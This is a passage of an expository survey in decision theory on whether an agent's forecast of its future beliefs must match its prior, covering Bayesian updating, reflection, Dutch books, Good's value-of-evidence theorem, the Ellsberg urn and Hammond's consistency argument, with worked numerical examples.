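# Anticipated Learning and Dynamic Consistency: Can an Agent's Forecast of What It Will Learn Disagree with Its Prior?

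## The question and the ideas it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know the state of the world. Much of it concerns agents that expect to learn something before they finish choosing, such as a doctor waiting for a test result. The agent starts with a *prior*, its present probabilities for the possible states. A *signal* is the evidence it is waiting for, and a *posterior* is the set of probabilities it holds once the signal has arrived. Before the signal arrives, the agent also has a *forecast*, a probability distribution over the posteriors it might hold later. Since the 1950s, economists, statisticians and philosophers have asked how closely the prior, forecast and posteriors must fit together for the agent to still want to follow its plan after seeing the signal.

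In a small example, demand for a new product is either high or low, and a firm gives each state a probability of 0.5. A market survey will come back good or bad, and it is right 80% of the time, so a good result has probability 0.8 if demand is high and 0.2 if demand is low. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the survey result in that state, then rescales so that the probabilities add to one. After a good survey, the probability of high demand is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. After a bad one, it is 0.2.

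The firm's numbers make the two results equally likely, so its expected posterior is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which equals its prior. Now suppose the firm feels hopeful about the survey and gives the good result a probability of 0.7, but leaves its other numbers unchanged. Its expected posterior becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The firm now gives high demand a probability of 0.5, but expects that by next week it will, on average, give it 0.62. Is it coherent for an agent to hold both views, and what happens to its plans if it does?

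### Three disagreements

The answer depends on which objects disagree, and two more terms help identify them. The *signal model* is the probability of each possible signal in each state of the world, here the 0.8 and the 0.2; some papers call it an experiment or an information structure. The *updating rule* maps each signal to the posterior the agent adopts, whether or not Bayes' rule would produce it. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, treat the updating rule and the forecast as separate objects and call a forecast *plausible* when its average posterior equals the prior. If the forecast gives probability r(x) to the posterior x, and the prior is p, plausibility requires that the sum of r(x) × x over all x equal p.

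Discussions of biased learning often conflate three mismatches. The average of the agent's forecast can differ from its prior, the agent's signal model can differ from the process that generates the signals, and the updating rule the agent expects to use can differ from the one it later uses.

The hopeful firm's forecast does not match its prior, and one can see this without knowing anything about real demand or real surveys. If q is the probability of a good result, the average posterior is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, which equals the prior of 0.5 only when q is 0.5. A q of 0.7 can fit the same prior if the posteriors are different. Suppose a firm believes that surveys come back good 95% of the time when demand is high and 45% of the time when it is low. It should then give a good result probability 0.7, but its posteriors would be about 0.68 and 0.08, and the average posterior would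 again be 0.5. The hopeful firm combines the 0.7 with posteriors that belong to a different signal model. Bohren and Hauser prove that some signal model generates a given forecast if and only if the forecast is plausible, so with a prior of 0.5 no signal model could generate the hopeful firm's average posterior of 0.62. A bookmaker who knows the firm's numbers can also sell it a set of bets on which the firm loses money whatever happens.

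Even a careful agent's forecast may not match a prior over the states. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study a decision maker who forecasts the data directly. Their example is a development economist evaluating a cash-transfer programme. She may be unable to put a prior on every possible joint distribution of outcomes, yet have well-grounded beliefs about the results such studies tend to produce. Once the data are in, she applies whatever statistical procedure she trusts. Nothing then ties her forecast to a prior over the states, and she may have no such prior for it to disagree with.

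A wrong signal model is a different problem, though it can produce the same number. Suppose the firm again forecasts each result with probability 0.5, but the survey actually comes back good 90% of the time when demand is high and 50% of the time when it is low. Good results then occur with frequency 0.7, and the firm moves to 0.8 after each one. Over many such surveys, its posteriors will average 0.62. The firm's own forecast still averages 0.5 and is plausible, but the firm is mistaken about surveys. Economists call its model *misspecified*, meaning that it differs from the process generating the signals. The test of plausibility cannot detect this, because it weights the average by the agent's own probabilities.

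Finally, the firm may mispredict how it will update. Suppose the survey is right 80% of the time and the firm expects to apply Bayes' rule, but when the result comes in it moves only half as far as it should, to 0.65 or 0.35. Its signal model is correct, and both the posteriors it forecasts and those it adopts average 0.5, so one can detect the error only by comparing the expected and adopted posteriors for each signal. Bohren and Hauser note that certain biases produce such a gap. With confirmation bias, for instance, the way an agent reads evidence changes with its current beliefs, and an agent that does not foresee this change will later use a different signal model from the one it expected to use.

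The two firms act differently if, after a good survey, they are offered a ticket that pays 1 if demand is high, at a price of 0.7. Both plan in advance to buy it, since they expect to value it at 0.8. The firm with the wrong signal model buys as planned and overpays, because Bayes' rule with the true frequencies gives high demand a probability of only 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64. The firm that moves half as far as it expected values the ticket at 0.65 and abandons its plan to buy.

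### Acts, plans and consistency

Most of the later work states these points in the language of Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. An *event* is a set of states, and an *act* is a map from states to consequences. For example, a ticket that pays 1 if demand is high is an act. Expected utility ranks an act f by the sum of p(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s, where p is the prior and u assigns a utility to each consequence. For an event E, fEh is the act that gives the results of f in the states of E and the results of h in all other states.

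A *plan* fixes a choice for every signal that might arrive, so before any signal arrives, a plan is an act like any other. A *decision tree* sets out the same problem in the order events happen, with chance nodes where the agent learns something and choice nodes where it acts. One way to solve a tree is backward induction, in which the agent works out what it would do at the last choice nodes, treats those choices as fixed, and works backward to the start.

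*Dynamic consistency* means that the plan an agent judges best in advance is still the one it judges best when the situation arises. Lim and Park mention two familiar breaches. A regulator publishes an approval rule for new drugs, then rejects a drug whose trial met every condition. A researcher commits to one estimator in a pre-analysis plan, then drops it after seeing how noisy the estimate is.

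The formal versions of dynamic consistency differ in strength, and some of the later disputes depend on the difference. Noor and Yang (2026) review a strong version in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. It requires that, for any acts f and g and any signal s, the agent prefers "f if s arrives" to "g if s arrives", with everything else held the same, exactly when it prefers f to g after seeing s. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, require only that the plan the agent chose remain best among the available acts that have the same results outside the event that occurred. Limiting the comparison to these acts makes sense because an agent that spreads a fixed budget over several bets will always wish, once it knows which event happened, that it had staked everything on that event, and this wish shouldn't count as inconsistency.

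Neither version requires the agent to be right. The overpaying firm, for example, is dynamically consistent. Noor and Yang show that an expected-utility agent satisfies the strong version if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule under some signal model of its own, and that model may be false.

*Consequentialism* here means that choice at a point in a decision tree depends only on what can still happen, not on past options or on branches now ruled out. It is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. Some authors use the word more narrowly. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), it means only that the agent does not care what an act would have yielded in states it knows did not occur. The wider meaning also rules out any influence from options the agent passed over. Backward induction needs the wider meaning because it solves each last choice as though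 nothing had come before.

The remaining idea is Savage's *sure-thing principle*. He introduced it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat were going to win, and that he would buy if he knew the Republican were, and concludes that he should buy. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage kept this as a loose, informal principle and used it to motivate several formal axioms. Most decision theorists now give the name to one of them, his postulate P2. It requires, for all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E, that

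fEh is at least as good as gEh if and only if fEh′ is at least as good as gEh′.

Under P2, the ranking of two acts does not depend on outcomes in states where they give the same result. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for an agent with a complete and transitive ranking, P2 is equivalent to a form of the businessman's case-by-case reasoning. In this form, if the states are divided into events, and switching from g to f on any one event is no loss whatever act is held fixed on the others, then f is at least as good as g overall. Expected utility satisfies P2 because states where the two acts give the same result add the same amount to both sums, and that amount cancels.

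P2 constrains an agent's choices at one moment and involves no signal, whereas dynamic consistency and consequentialism relate choices at different moments. Yet an agent that violates P2 can run into trouble as soon as it receives a signal, and the standard example uses an urn.

### Ambiguity and the urn

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty that the agent does not represent with a single probability distribution. The agent may use a set of priors instead. *Maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over that set.

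The 80% signal illustrates the rule and how the gap between expected and actual updating reappears here. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) starts with priors for the high state that run from 0.3 to 0.7. After a good signal, applying Bayes' rule to each prior gives a range from about 0.63 to 0.90. A risky option pays 1 in the high state and −1 in the low state, so it is worth about 0.26 at the bottom of that range. A safe option pays 0.3, so the agent plans to take it. But when the signal arrives, the agent builds a new range around its central estimate of 0.8, say from 0.7 to 0.9. The risky option is now worth 0.4 in the worst case, so the agent takes it instead of the safe one.

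The urn goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described one with 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in unknown proportion. Hanany and Klibanoff's version has 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. The agent's priors, in the order black, red, yellow, are all the triples (1/3, a, 2/3 − a) with a between 1/4 and 5/12, which corresponds to between 30 and 50 red balls. The urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 80 red balls. The narrower range comes from the agent, which discounts the extremes and treats red and yellow alike. Utility equals the payoff.

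| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Expected utility | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | 0 | a | 1/4 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − a | 7/12 |

The agent chooses black over red because it values a bet on black at 1/3 and a bet on red at 1/4. It chooses red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow because it values those bets at 2/3 and 7/12. Ellsberg thought these choices were typical, but no single prior yields both. The first requires black to be more probable than red, and the second requires the reverse. The choices also violate P2, because they differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and within each choice a yellow ball pays the same on both bets.

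Whether this is a mistake is an old dispute. Ellsberg held that even a fully rational agent may choose this way, and *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds his case convincing. *On rereading Savage* (2021) cautions that an agent betting on separate, independent draws does not obviously violate the sure-thing principle. How common the pattern is in practice is also less settled than its fame suggests. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested the full set of axioms in laboratory choices and found people as consistent with expected utility under uncertainty as under known risks. However, rival theories had more scope to explain choices under uncertainty, and subjects varied a good deal.

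Now suppose there is another stage. After the draw, but before the agent settles its bet, someone tells the agent whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the bet ends and pays 0 in the black-or-red problem and 1 in the problem where yellow wins. Otherwise, the agent chooses between black and red. The information seems to change nothing important, because the choice already mattered only when the ball was not yellow. So the agent's best plans are still to bet on black if yellow pays 0 and on red if yellow pays 1.

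Once the agent hears "not yellow", though, it faces the same choice in both problems. The ball is black or red, and naming the right colour pays 1. Under consequentialism, what yellow would have paid no longer matters, so the agent must rank the two bets the same way in both problems. Unless it is exactly indifferent, it will then abandon one of its two plans. Hanany and Klibanoff conclude that no theory that implies backward induction can produce the Ellsberg choices here. Under the most common rule for updating a set of priors, which applies Bayes' rule to each of them, the agent bets on black both times. It had planned to bet on red when yellow pays because red and yellow together make up a known 80 balls, but once yellow is ruled out, that known total no longer protects it.

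The agent's problem is that it lacks a single forecast, since its probability of hearing "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4. None of the three mismatches from the survey example causes this problem. The agent has made no error about the urn, and it may know exactly how it will update. Each of its priors even passes the test of averages. With a = 1/4, the chance of hearing "not yellow" is 7/12 and the posterior for black is 4/7. With a = 5/12, the figures are 3/4 and 4/9. Both products are 1/3, the prior probability of black.

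## 1954 to 1984: why expected future belief should equal present belief

Theorists first studied a simpler agent than the one facing the urn. It has a single prior, expects some evidence and thinks it knows how it will respond. By 1984 they had two arguments that this agent's expected posterior should equal its prior. An agent whose expected posterior differs from its prior may refuse free evidence, and a bookmaker can arrange bets on which it loses whatever happens.

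### Savage's conditional preferences and Strotz's planner

Savage's businessman reasons about what he would do if he knew the election result, so Savage had to explain what a preference "given" an event is. He did this by changing the two acts so that they give the same results outside the event E, and then asking which of the changed acts the agent prefers now. His postulate P2 guarantees that the answer does not depend on what those shared results are. An expected-utility agent ranks the changed acts the same way it would rank the original acts after updating on E by Bayes' rule.

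Savage's construction concerns only the preferences an agent has now. He also took the agent's preference given E to be the one it will have after learning E, so that conditional probability describes learning from experience. His axioms do not require this, because an agent can satisfy all of them now and still respond to later evidence in any way. The proof that an agent must use Bayes' rule to plan consistently came decades later.

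In a 1955–56 paper on inconsistency in planning over time, the economist Robert Strotz studied an agent whose later preferences conflict with its earlier ones. Suppose a student gives full weight to today's effort and benefits, and half weight to those of any later day. On Monday she considers revising on Tuesday, which will take effort she values at 3 that day and bring a benefit of 4 in Wednesday's test. On Monday, revising is worth (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 to her, so she plans to do it. On Tuesday it is worth 4/2 − 3 = −1, so she does not. Strotz showed that only discounting at a constant rate avoids such reversals. An agent that foresees the reversal can bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. If it cannot, Strotz advised *consistent planning*, choosing the best plan among those the agent expects to carry out. A student who planned this way would not pay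 on Monday for a library desk on Tuesday, because she would expect not to revise.

The student in this story receives no evidence and never changes beliefs about the world. Strotz's contribution was to make the agent's forecast of its own later choices part of the problem and allow that forecast to conflict with what the agent now thinks best.

### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good asked why a Bayesian should collect new evidence, and answered with a short theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

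An agent can choose an act now, or see a signal first and then choose from the same acts. If it chooses now, the best it can get is

max over a of Σₛ p(s) u(a, s).

If it waits, it will pick the best act for each signal e, so it expects

Σₑ p(e) × [max over a of Σₛ p(s | e) u(a, s)].

Let a* be the act the agent would choose now. The prior probability of each state is the average of its posterior probabilities, p(s) = Σₑ p(e) p(s | e), so the expected utility of a* equals the average, over the signals, of its expected utility after each one. Since a* is still available after each signal, the best act at that point is worth at least as much as a*. The expected utility of waiting is therefore at least as high as that of choosing now, and it is strictly higher if some signal the agent thinks possible would make another act better than a*.

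The firm has a prior of 0.5 that demand is high, and a survey that is right 80% of the time. It can accept a bet that pays 1 if demand is high and −1 if demand is low. Without the survey, accepting and declining are both worth 0. After a good survey, the bet is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the firm accepts. After a bad one, it is worth −0.6, so the firm declines and gets 0. The two results are equally likely, so waiting for the survey has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3.

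The rewriting step requires the average posterior to equal the prior, and the hopeful firm shows what happens when it doesn't. Because the firm gives a good survey a probability of 0.7, it expects 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 from the same bet and would overpay for the survey. With a different bet, it would pay to avoid the survey. Suppose a ticket costs 0.1 and pays 1 if demand is *low*. The firm will value the ticket at 0.2 after a good survey and at 0.8 after a bad one, so it will buy either way and the survey cannot change its decision. Yet it values buying now at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and buying after the survey at 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28. It would therefore pay up to 0.12 to decide without the survey. This amount equals the gap between its average posterior of 0.62 and its prior of 0.5.

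Good's theorem also assumes that getting the evidence involves no expense, delay, distress or other burden. Gathering it must not change the states, the payoffs or the available acts, as a survey might if it alerted a competitor. The agent must know which signal it has received, and must expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose by its current utilities. Strotz's student fails the last condition, and an agent like her can have good reason to keep her later self uninformed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions. The agent also needs a single prior, since *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how to decide with them.

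### Reflection and the sure loss

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a direct rule for an agent's opinions about its own future opinions. If P is the agent's present probability and P′ the one it will have later, his principle of *reflection* requires, for any event A and any value x that the agent thinks P′(A) might take,

P(A | P′(A) = x) = x.

The agent's probability for rain, given that it will later assign rain a probability of 0.9, should be 0.9. Averaging over the possible later probabilities shows that reflection makes the forecast plausible. In 1983 the statistician Michael Goldstein had published a related result, that the agent's present expectation of any quantity should equal what it now expects its later expectation to be.

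An agent that meets both conditions can still expect to change its mind. It may assign an event a probability of 0.5 today and be sure that in five minutes it will assign either 0 or 1, but it cannot foresee the direction of the change. *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, an online essay, compares this with a stock market, where traders who can foresee tomorrow's price will trade until today's price matches it.

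Requiring the average posterior for a single event to match its prior is a weaker condition than reflection. Suppose the firm now foresees that it will move only half as far as it should, to 0.65 or 0.35. Its average posterior still matches its prior. But conditional on its posterior being 0.65, the survey was good, so the firm should give high demand a probability of 0.8. The firm violates Goldstein's condition, which applies to every quantity. A ticket that pays 1 only if demand is high *and* the survey is good is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the firm today, but the firm expects to value it later at 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 on average.

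Van Fraassen argued for reflection by showing that an agent that violates it will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The hopeful firm is one such agent. It considers a ticket's fair price to be the payout times the probability of winning. Today it sells the bookmaker, for 0.5, a ticket that pays 1 if demand is high. It also buys, for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, a ticket that pays 0.6 if the survey is good. When the survey arrives, the bookmaker offers to sell back the first ticket at whatever the firm then thinks it is worth.

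| | Good survey | Bad survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sells ticket on high demand | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Pays for ticket on a good survey | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Collects on that ticket | +0.60 | 0 |
| Buys back ticket on high demand | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| Total | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The firm has bought back the only ticket that depended on demand, so demand no longer affects the outcome. The loss is again 0.12, the difference between 0.62 and 0.5.

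These figures fit two different agents. If 0.8 and 0.2 are the probabilities that the firm *now* gives to high demand conditional on a good or a bad survey, then its present beliefs contradict one another, and the bookmaker can exploit them today with tickets that lapse if the survey goes the other way. The firm might instead know that the survey comes back good 90% of the time when demand is high and 50% of the time when it is low. It then gives a good survey probability 0.7, and thinks that a good result would warrant about 0.64 and a bad one about 0.17. These average 0.5, weighted by the probability of each result, so its present beliefs are consistent. But it expects to overreact and move to 0.8 after a good result, or to 0.2 after a bad one. This firm violates reflection and loses the same 0.12. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives the general form of the bets, which take d × (x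 − n) from an agent that gives probability d to having the posterior x and, conditional on having it, gives the event probability n. For the overreacting firm, that is about 0.11 for the posterior of 0.8 and 0.01 for the posterior of 0.2.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent who foresees the whole sequence of bets will refuse the first ones. This is Strotz's consistent planning applied to gambling. Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms answered them convincingly in 1993. But a more damaging objection is that some agents seem right to violate reflection.

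### Foreseen forgetting and foreseen folly

In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Your later probability for having eaten spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. Under Reflection, it should also be 0.1 now, even though you are eating the spaghetti. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes anyone who takes it 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who learns that they are about to take it has learned nothing about whether they can fly.

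In Frank Arntzenius's case, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of mountains. You are now on the mountain path and can see that you are. But once you arrive, you will give the mountain route a probability of only 1/2, because you would have mountain memories whichever route you had taken. This will happen even though you have lost no memories.

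Christensen concluded that the betting argument is faulty whenever the bets are made at different times. In Christensen's view, a person who believes something on Monday and denies it on Tuesday is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* similarly holds that, for judging rationality, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. A serious drawback of this position is that it conflicts with Bayesian updating as well as with reflection. Briggs objects that people cannot infer or plan without some coherence between their present and future beliefs, and tries to keep the argument for Bayesian updating while dropping the one for unrestricted reflection.

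The repair starts by requiring the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and that what it takes as evidence will be true. Briggs shows that, given some idealizing assumptions about self-knowledge, reflection then follows from the probability axioms, without an argument about bets. Several signals might lead the agent to the posterior x. If it uses Bayes' rule, its present probability for the event given each of those signals is x. Its present probability given that its posterior will be x is an average over those signals, so it is also x. The spaghetti eater, the drug taker and the traveller all expect to break one of the two conditions.

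Few people are certain that they will never misjudge evidence, so Briggs adds a correction for those who are not:

P(A | P′(A) = x) = x − D,

where D is the amount by which the agent expects x to overshoot what its evidence will support. For the overreacting firm, D is about 0.16 when x is 0.8. Maher's example involves Persi, a magician so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he reports about a coin toss, though you are only 90% sure that he knows the result. If he reports heads, you should now give heads 0.95, which allows for a lucky guess, and D is 0.05. With the drug, D is generally large enough to leave your present belief where it was. D can also be zero by luck, when an agent expects to overrate its evidence exactly as much as it underrates it.

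The repaired principle still applies to one of the supposed counterexamples, and Briggs accepts the result. A scientist in a small town thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. If she expects her later doubts to rest on true and unmisleading evidence, she should lower her confidence now. That seems right, because she already has evidence about her discovery in the record of other small-town scientists.

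Briggs explains the sure loss by distinguishing *incoherence*, where the bets lose in every possible situation, from *self-doubt*, where they lose only in situations where the agent has the beliefs that lead it to accept them all. The hopeful firm whose present numbers conflict will lose on the bookmaker's bets whatever happens. The overreacting firm loses only if it does overreact. If it responded sensibly to a good survey, it would not pay 0.8 to buy the ticket back, and the opening bets could then make money. This firm violates reflection by suspecting that it will update badly, and that suspicion may be reasonable.

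The distinction is plausible for these two firms, though it has met resistance as a general test. Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that it sets the bar for coherence unreasonably high, because it counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherence. Replying to examples modelled on Ulysses, van Fraassen (1995) defended the reflection principle without appealing to bets, arguing among other things that an agent committed to Bayes' rule must satisfy it. Jonathan Weisberg found the flaw in that argument in 2007. An agent that will in fact update by Bayes' rule may not believe that it will. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, treats van Fraassen's principle as one for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting. According to the more recent *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers now find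 unrestricted reflection implausible.

### Agents unsure what their evidence supports

Forgetting and drugs make the later self a worse judge than the present one, but Reflection also fails for some agents whose later beliefs are plainly better. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021), first circulated as a discussion paper in 1989, gives an early example. A scientist thinks the ozone layer is equally likely to be intact or to be decaying and giving off gamma rays. If there are gamma rays, she notices them and becomes certain of decay. If there are none, she does not notice their absence, and her probability of decay stays at 0.5. Her average posterior for decay is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

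A Bayesian would have treated the silence as evidence. In the standard model, the sets of states that an agent might end up considering possible form a *partition*, meaning that any two are either identical or have no state in common. The scientist's two sets overlap because she considers decay possible in both states. Fukuda (2019), in *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets*, proves that such an agent's prior cannot equal its average posterior. If the two are equal, and the agent is certain of what it knows and knows its own probabilities, then its information almost surely forms a partition and it updates by Bayes' rule.

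Yet the scientist is no worse off for having the evidence. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the layer is decaying and −2 if it is not. The bet is worth −0.5 on her prior, so she declines it without the evidence. With the evidence, she accepts only when the layer is decaying and gains 0.5 on average. Geanakoplos proves that information that does not form a partition is never worse, in any decision, than coarser information that does, provided three conditions hold, and that it can be worse if any of them fails. First, the agent must always consider the true state possible. Second, if it knows something in one state, it must also know it in every other state it then considers possible. Third, any two of its information sets must either not overlap or lie one inside the other.

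A small change in the information can break the last condition and leave the agent worse off for knowing more. Suppose states a, b and c have probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. In state a the agent thinks the state is a or b, in state c it thinks the state is b or c, and in state b it knows the state is b. A bet pays 1 in state b and −1 otherwise. In states a and c the agent gives b a probability of 3/5, so it bets in every state and loses 1/7 on average, whereas with no information it would have declined the bet.

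In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) extend this approach to agents with *modest* beliefs, who may be unsure what their own evidence supports. Suppose two states, *a* and *b*, are equally likely, and the agent's later probability for *a* will be 0.9 if *a* is true and 0.2 if *b* is true. An agent that could identify its own posterior exactly would infer *a* from the 0.9 and become certain, because it reaches 0.9 only when *a* is true. The modest agent cannot do this, perhaps because the evidence is hard to interpret. Reflection therefore fails automatically, since the present probability of *a*, given that the later probability will be 0.9, is 1. The agent also fails the test of averages, because its average posterior is 0.55 and its prior is 0.5. But its later belief is nearer the truth than its prior in each state, so it has good reason to prefer deciding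 later.

One popular repair is for the agent to adopt its later beliefs as they would be once it was told that those were its beliefs. Dorst and colleagues reject this as too weak, because it allows an agent to defer to beliefs it knows to be backwards. Such beliefs would assign a probability of 0.2 to a if a is true and 0.8 to a if b is true. The bet that pays 1 in a and −2 in b distinguishes the cases. They all start from a prior of 0.5, so without evidence the agent declines the bet and gets 0.

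| Evidence | Later probability of a | Average | Expected payoff with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey that is right 80% of the time | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gamma rays, with silence unnoticed | 1 in a, 0.5 in b | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Modest but informative | 0.9 in a, 0.2 in b | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Backwards | 0.2 in a, 0.8 in b | 0.5 | −1 |

Once an agent can be unsure of its own posterior, a matching average is neither necessary nor sufficient for evidence to be worth having. Dorst and colleagues identify the condition that is. Their principle of *total trust* requires, for every quantity X and every threshold t, that

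E(X | E′(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where E is the agent's present expectation and E′ its later one. On the supposition that it will later estimate X to be at least t, the agent should now estimate X to be at least t. They prove that an agent satisfies total trust exactly when, for every possible decision, it would rather decide with its later beliefs than with its present ones. Reflection implies total trust, but total trust leaves room for modesty. Learning that a later estimate is high may tell the agent something its later self does not know, but this should only push the estimate higher.

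The condition has to cover all quantities because probabilities alone are not enough. In one of their examples, with three states, an agent trusts its later probabilities, even conditional ones, in this one-sided way. Yet a bet that pays 29, −3 and −13 in the three states is worth taking under every posterior the agent might have, even though its expected value under the prior is −0.26.

The ozone scientist satisfies total trust, but a bookmaker can still guarantee that she loses money. She sells for 0.5 a ticket that pays 1 if there is decay, buys for 0.25 a ticket that pays 0.5 if there is decay, and later buys back the first ticket at her posterior, which is 1 if there is decay and 0.5 if there is not. She loses 0.25 in both states. This works only because the buy-back price differs between the states. If the bookmaker has to name one price in advance, say 0.8, she pays it only when there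 is decay, and gains 0.25 when there is none. Dorst and colleagues prove that a set of bets with options fixed in advance can guarantee a loss to an agent if and only if the agent violates total trust. They are inclined to doubt that a sure loss from varying prices shows irrationality, but they leave the question open.

The overreacting firm loses even at fixed prices. Today it would pay 0.01 for an agreement to sell a ticket on high demand for 0.7 if the survey is good, since it thinks the ticket would then be worth only 0.64. After a good survey, the firm actually values the ticket at 0.8, so it buys one from the bookmaker for 0.7, and the two trades cancel. If the survey is bad, no trade takes place. Either way, the firm has lost the 0.01 it paid for the agreement.

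Underreaction is less harmful. For an agent certain of its own posterior, total trust over every quantity implies full reflection, but Dorst and colleagues point out that trusting its later self only on a particular question does not. The firm that will move to 0.65 instead of 0.8 violates reflection, yet for any decision whose payoff depends on demand alone, it does at least as well by waiting for the survey. If 0.65 is enough to change its choice, 0.8 would have justified the change too. It can lose only on bets that also depend on the survey result. For example, after a good survey it would sell a ticket on high demand for 0.7, though it can see today that the ticket would be worth 0.8.

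## 1988 to 2002: the proof that consistent planners update by Bayes' rule

The arguments from free evidence and sure losses assume that an agent already has a probability for every state, and concern how its later probabilities should relate to those earlier ones. Between 1988 and 2002, economists tried to do without that assumption. They concluded that an agent that acts consistently in every decision tree must maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. Much of the debate since has been over what "consistently" may include.

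### Hammond's trees

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proposed judging behaviour in a decision tree only by its consequences. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates and refines the argument. He draws on Savage's story of a man buying a car who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because that seems little next to the car's price. If he already had the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. He can foresee that buying the radio would be a mistake, and Hammond wants a rational agent to avoid every such foreseeable mistake in any finite tree.

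This imposes two requirements. If two trees offer the same set of possible consequences, the agent's choices must lead to the same consequences in both, however the trees arrange those choices. When the agent reaches a node partway through a tree, it must treat the rest as a new tree that starts there.

Savage's P2 follows from comparing two trees. In the first, the agent learns whether event E has occurred, then chooses between f and g if it has and gets h if it hasn't. In the second, the agent chooses between fEh and gEh at the outset. Both trees offer the same two acts, so the agent must end up with the same one. But in the first tree it chooses at a node where only f and g remain, so its choice cannot depend on h. Its choice between fEh and gEh therefore cannot depend on h either, which is P2. Replacing E with a chance event of known probability gives the *independence axiom*. Under this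 axiom, an agent that prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with a third.

Hammond proves that an agent can behave this way in all finite trees if and only if its rankings are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. These conditions do not quite imply that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent that first minimizes its chance of dying, and considers money only to break ties, would meet all the conditions. But no utility function could represent its choices, because no sum of money would make up for the slightest extra risk. Hammond excludes this agent with a continuity axiom.

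He also needs the agent to have the same tastes in every state. Otherwise its choices reveal only a value v(s, y) for receiving y in state s, and a large difference between two such values could mean either that the agent thinks s likely or that it cares a great deal about its payoff there. If tastes are the same everywhere, v(s, y) has the form αₛ + ρₛu(y), where ρₛ is a positive weight on the state. For an event E inside a larger event F, the agent's probabilities are then

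P(E | F) = (sum of ρₛ over E) / (sum of ρₛ over F).

The weights stay the same when the agent learns F. It drops the states outside F and rescales the rest, as Bayes' rule requires.

All the weights have to be positive. If a tree could contain a branch of probability zero, a choice between f and g on that branch would not affect the overall consequences, so Hammond's requirements would make the agent indifferent between every f and g.

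### Machina's reply

A bookmaker can use Hammond's point to make money from the maxmin agent with the 120-ball urn. Suppose the agent holds a bet on black or yellow, which it values at 7/12. It will pay 0.01 to exchange this for a bet on red or yellow, which it values at 2/3. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins 1, as it would have with the original bet. If it learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each of its priors, its lowest value for black is 4/9 and its lowest value for red is 3/7, so it pays another 0.01 to switch back. The agent therefore ends up with the payoff of its original bet, minus 0.01 if the ball is yellow and 0.02 otherwise.

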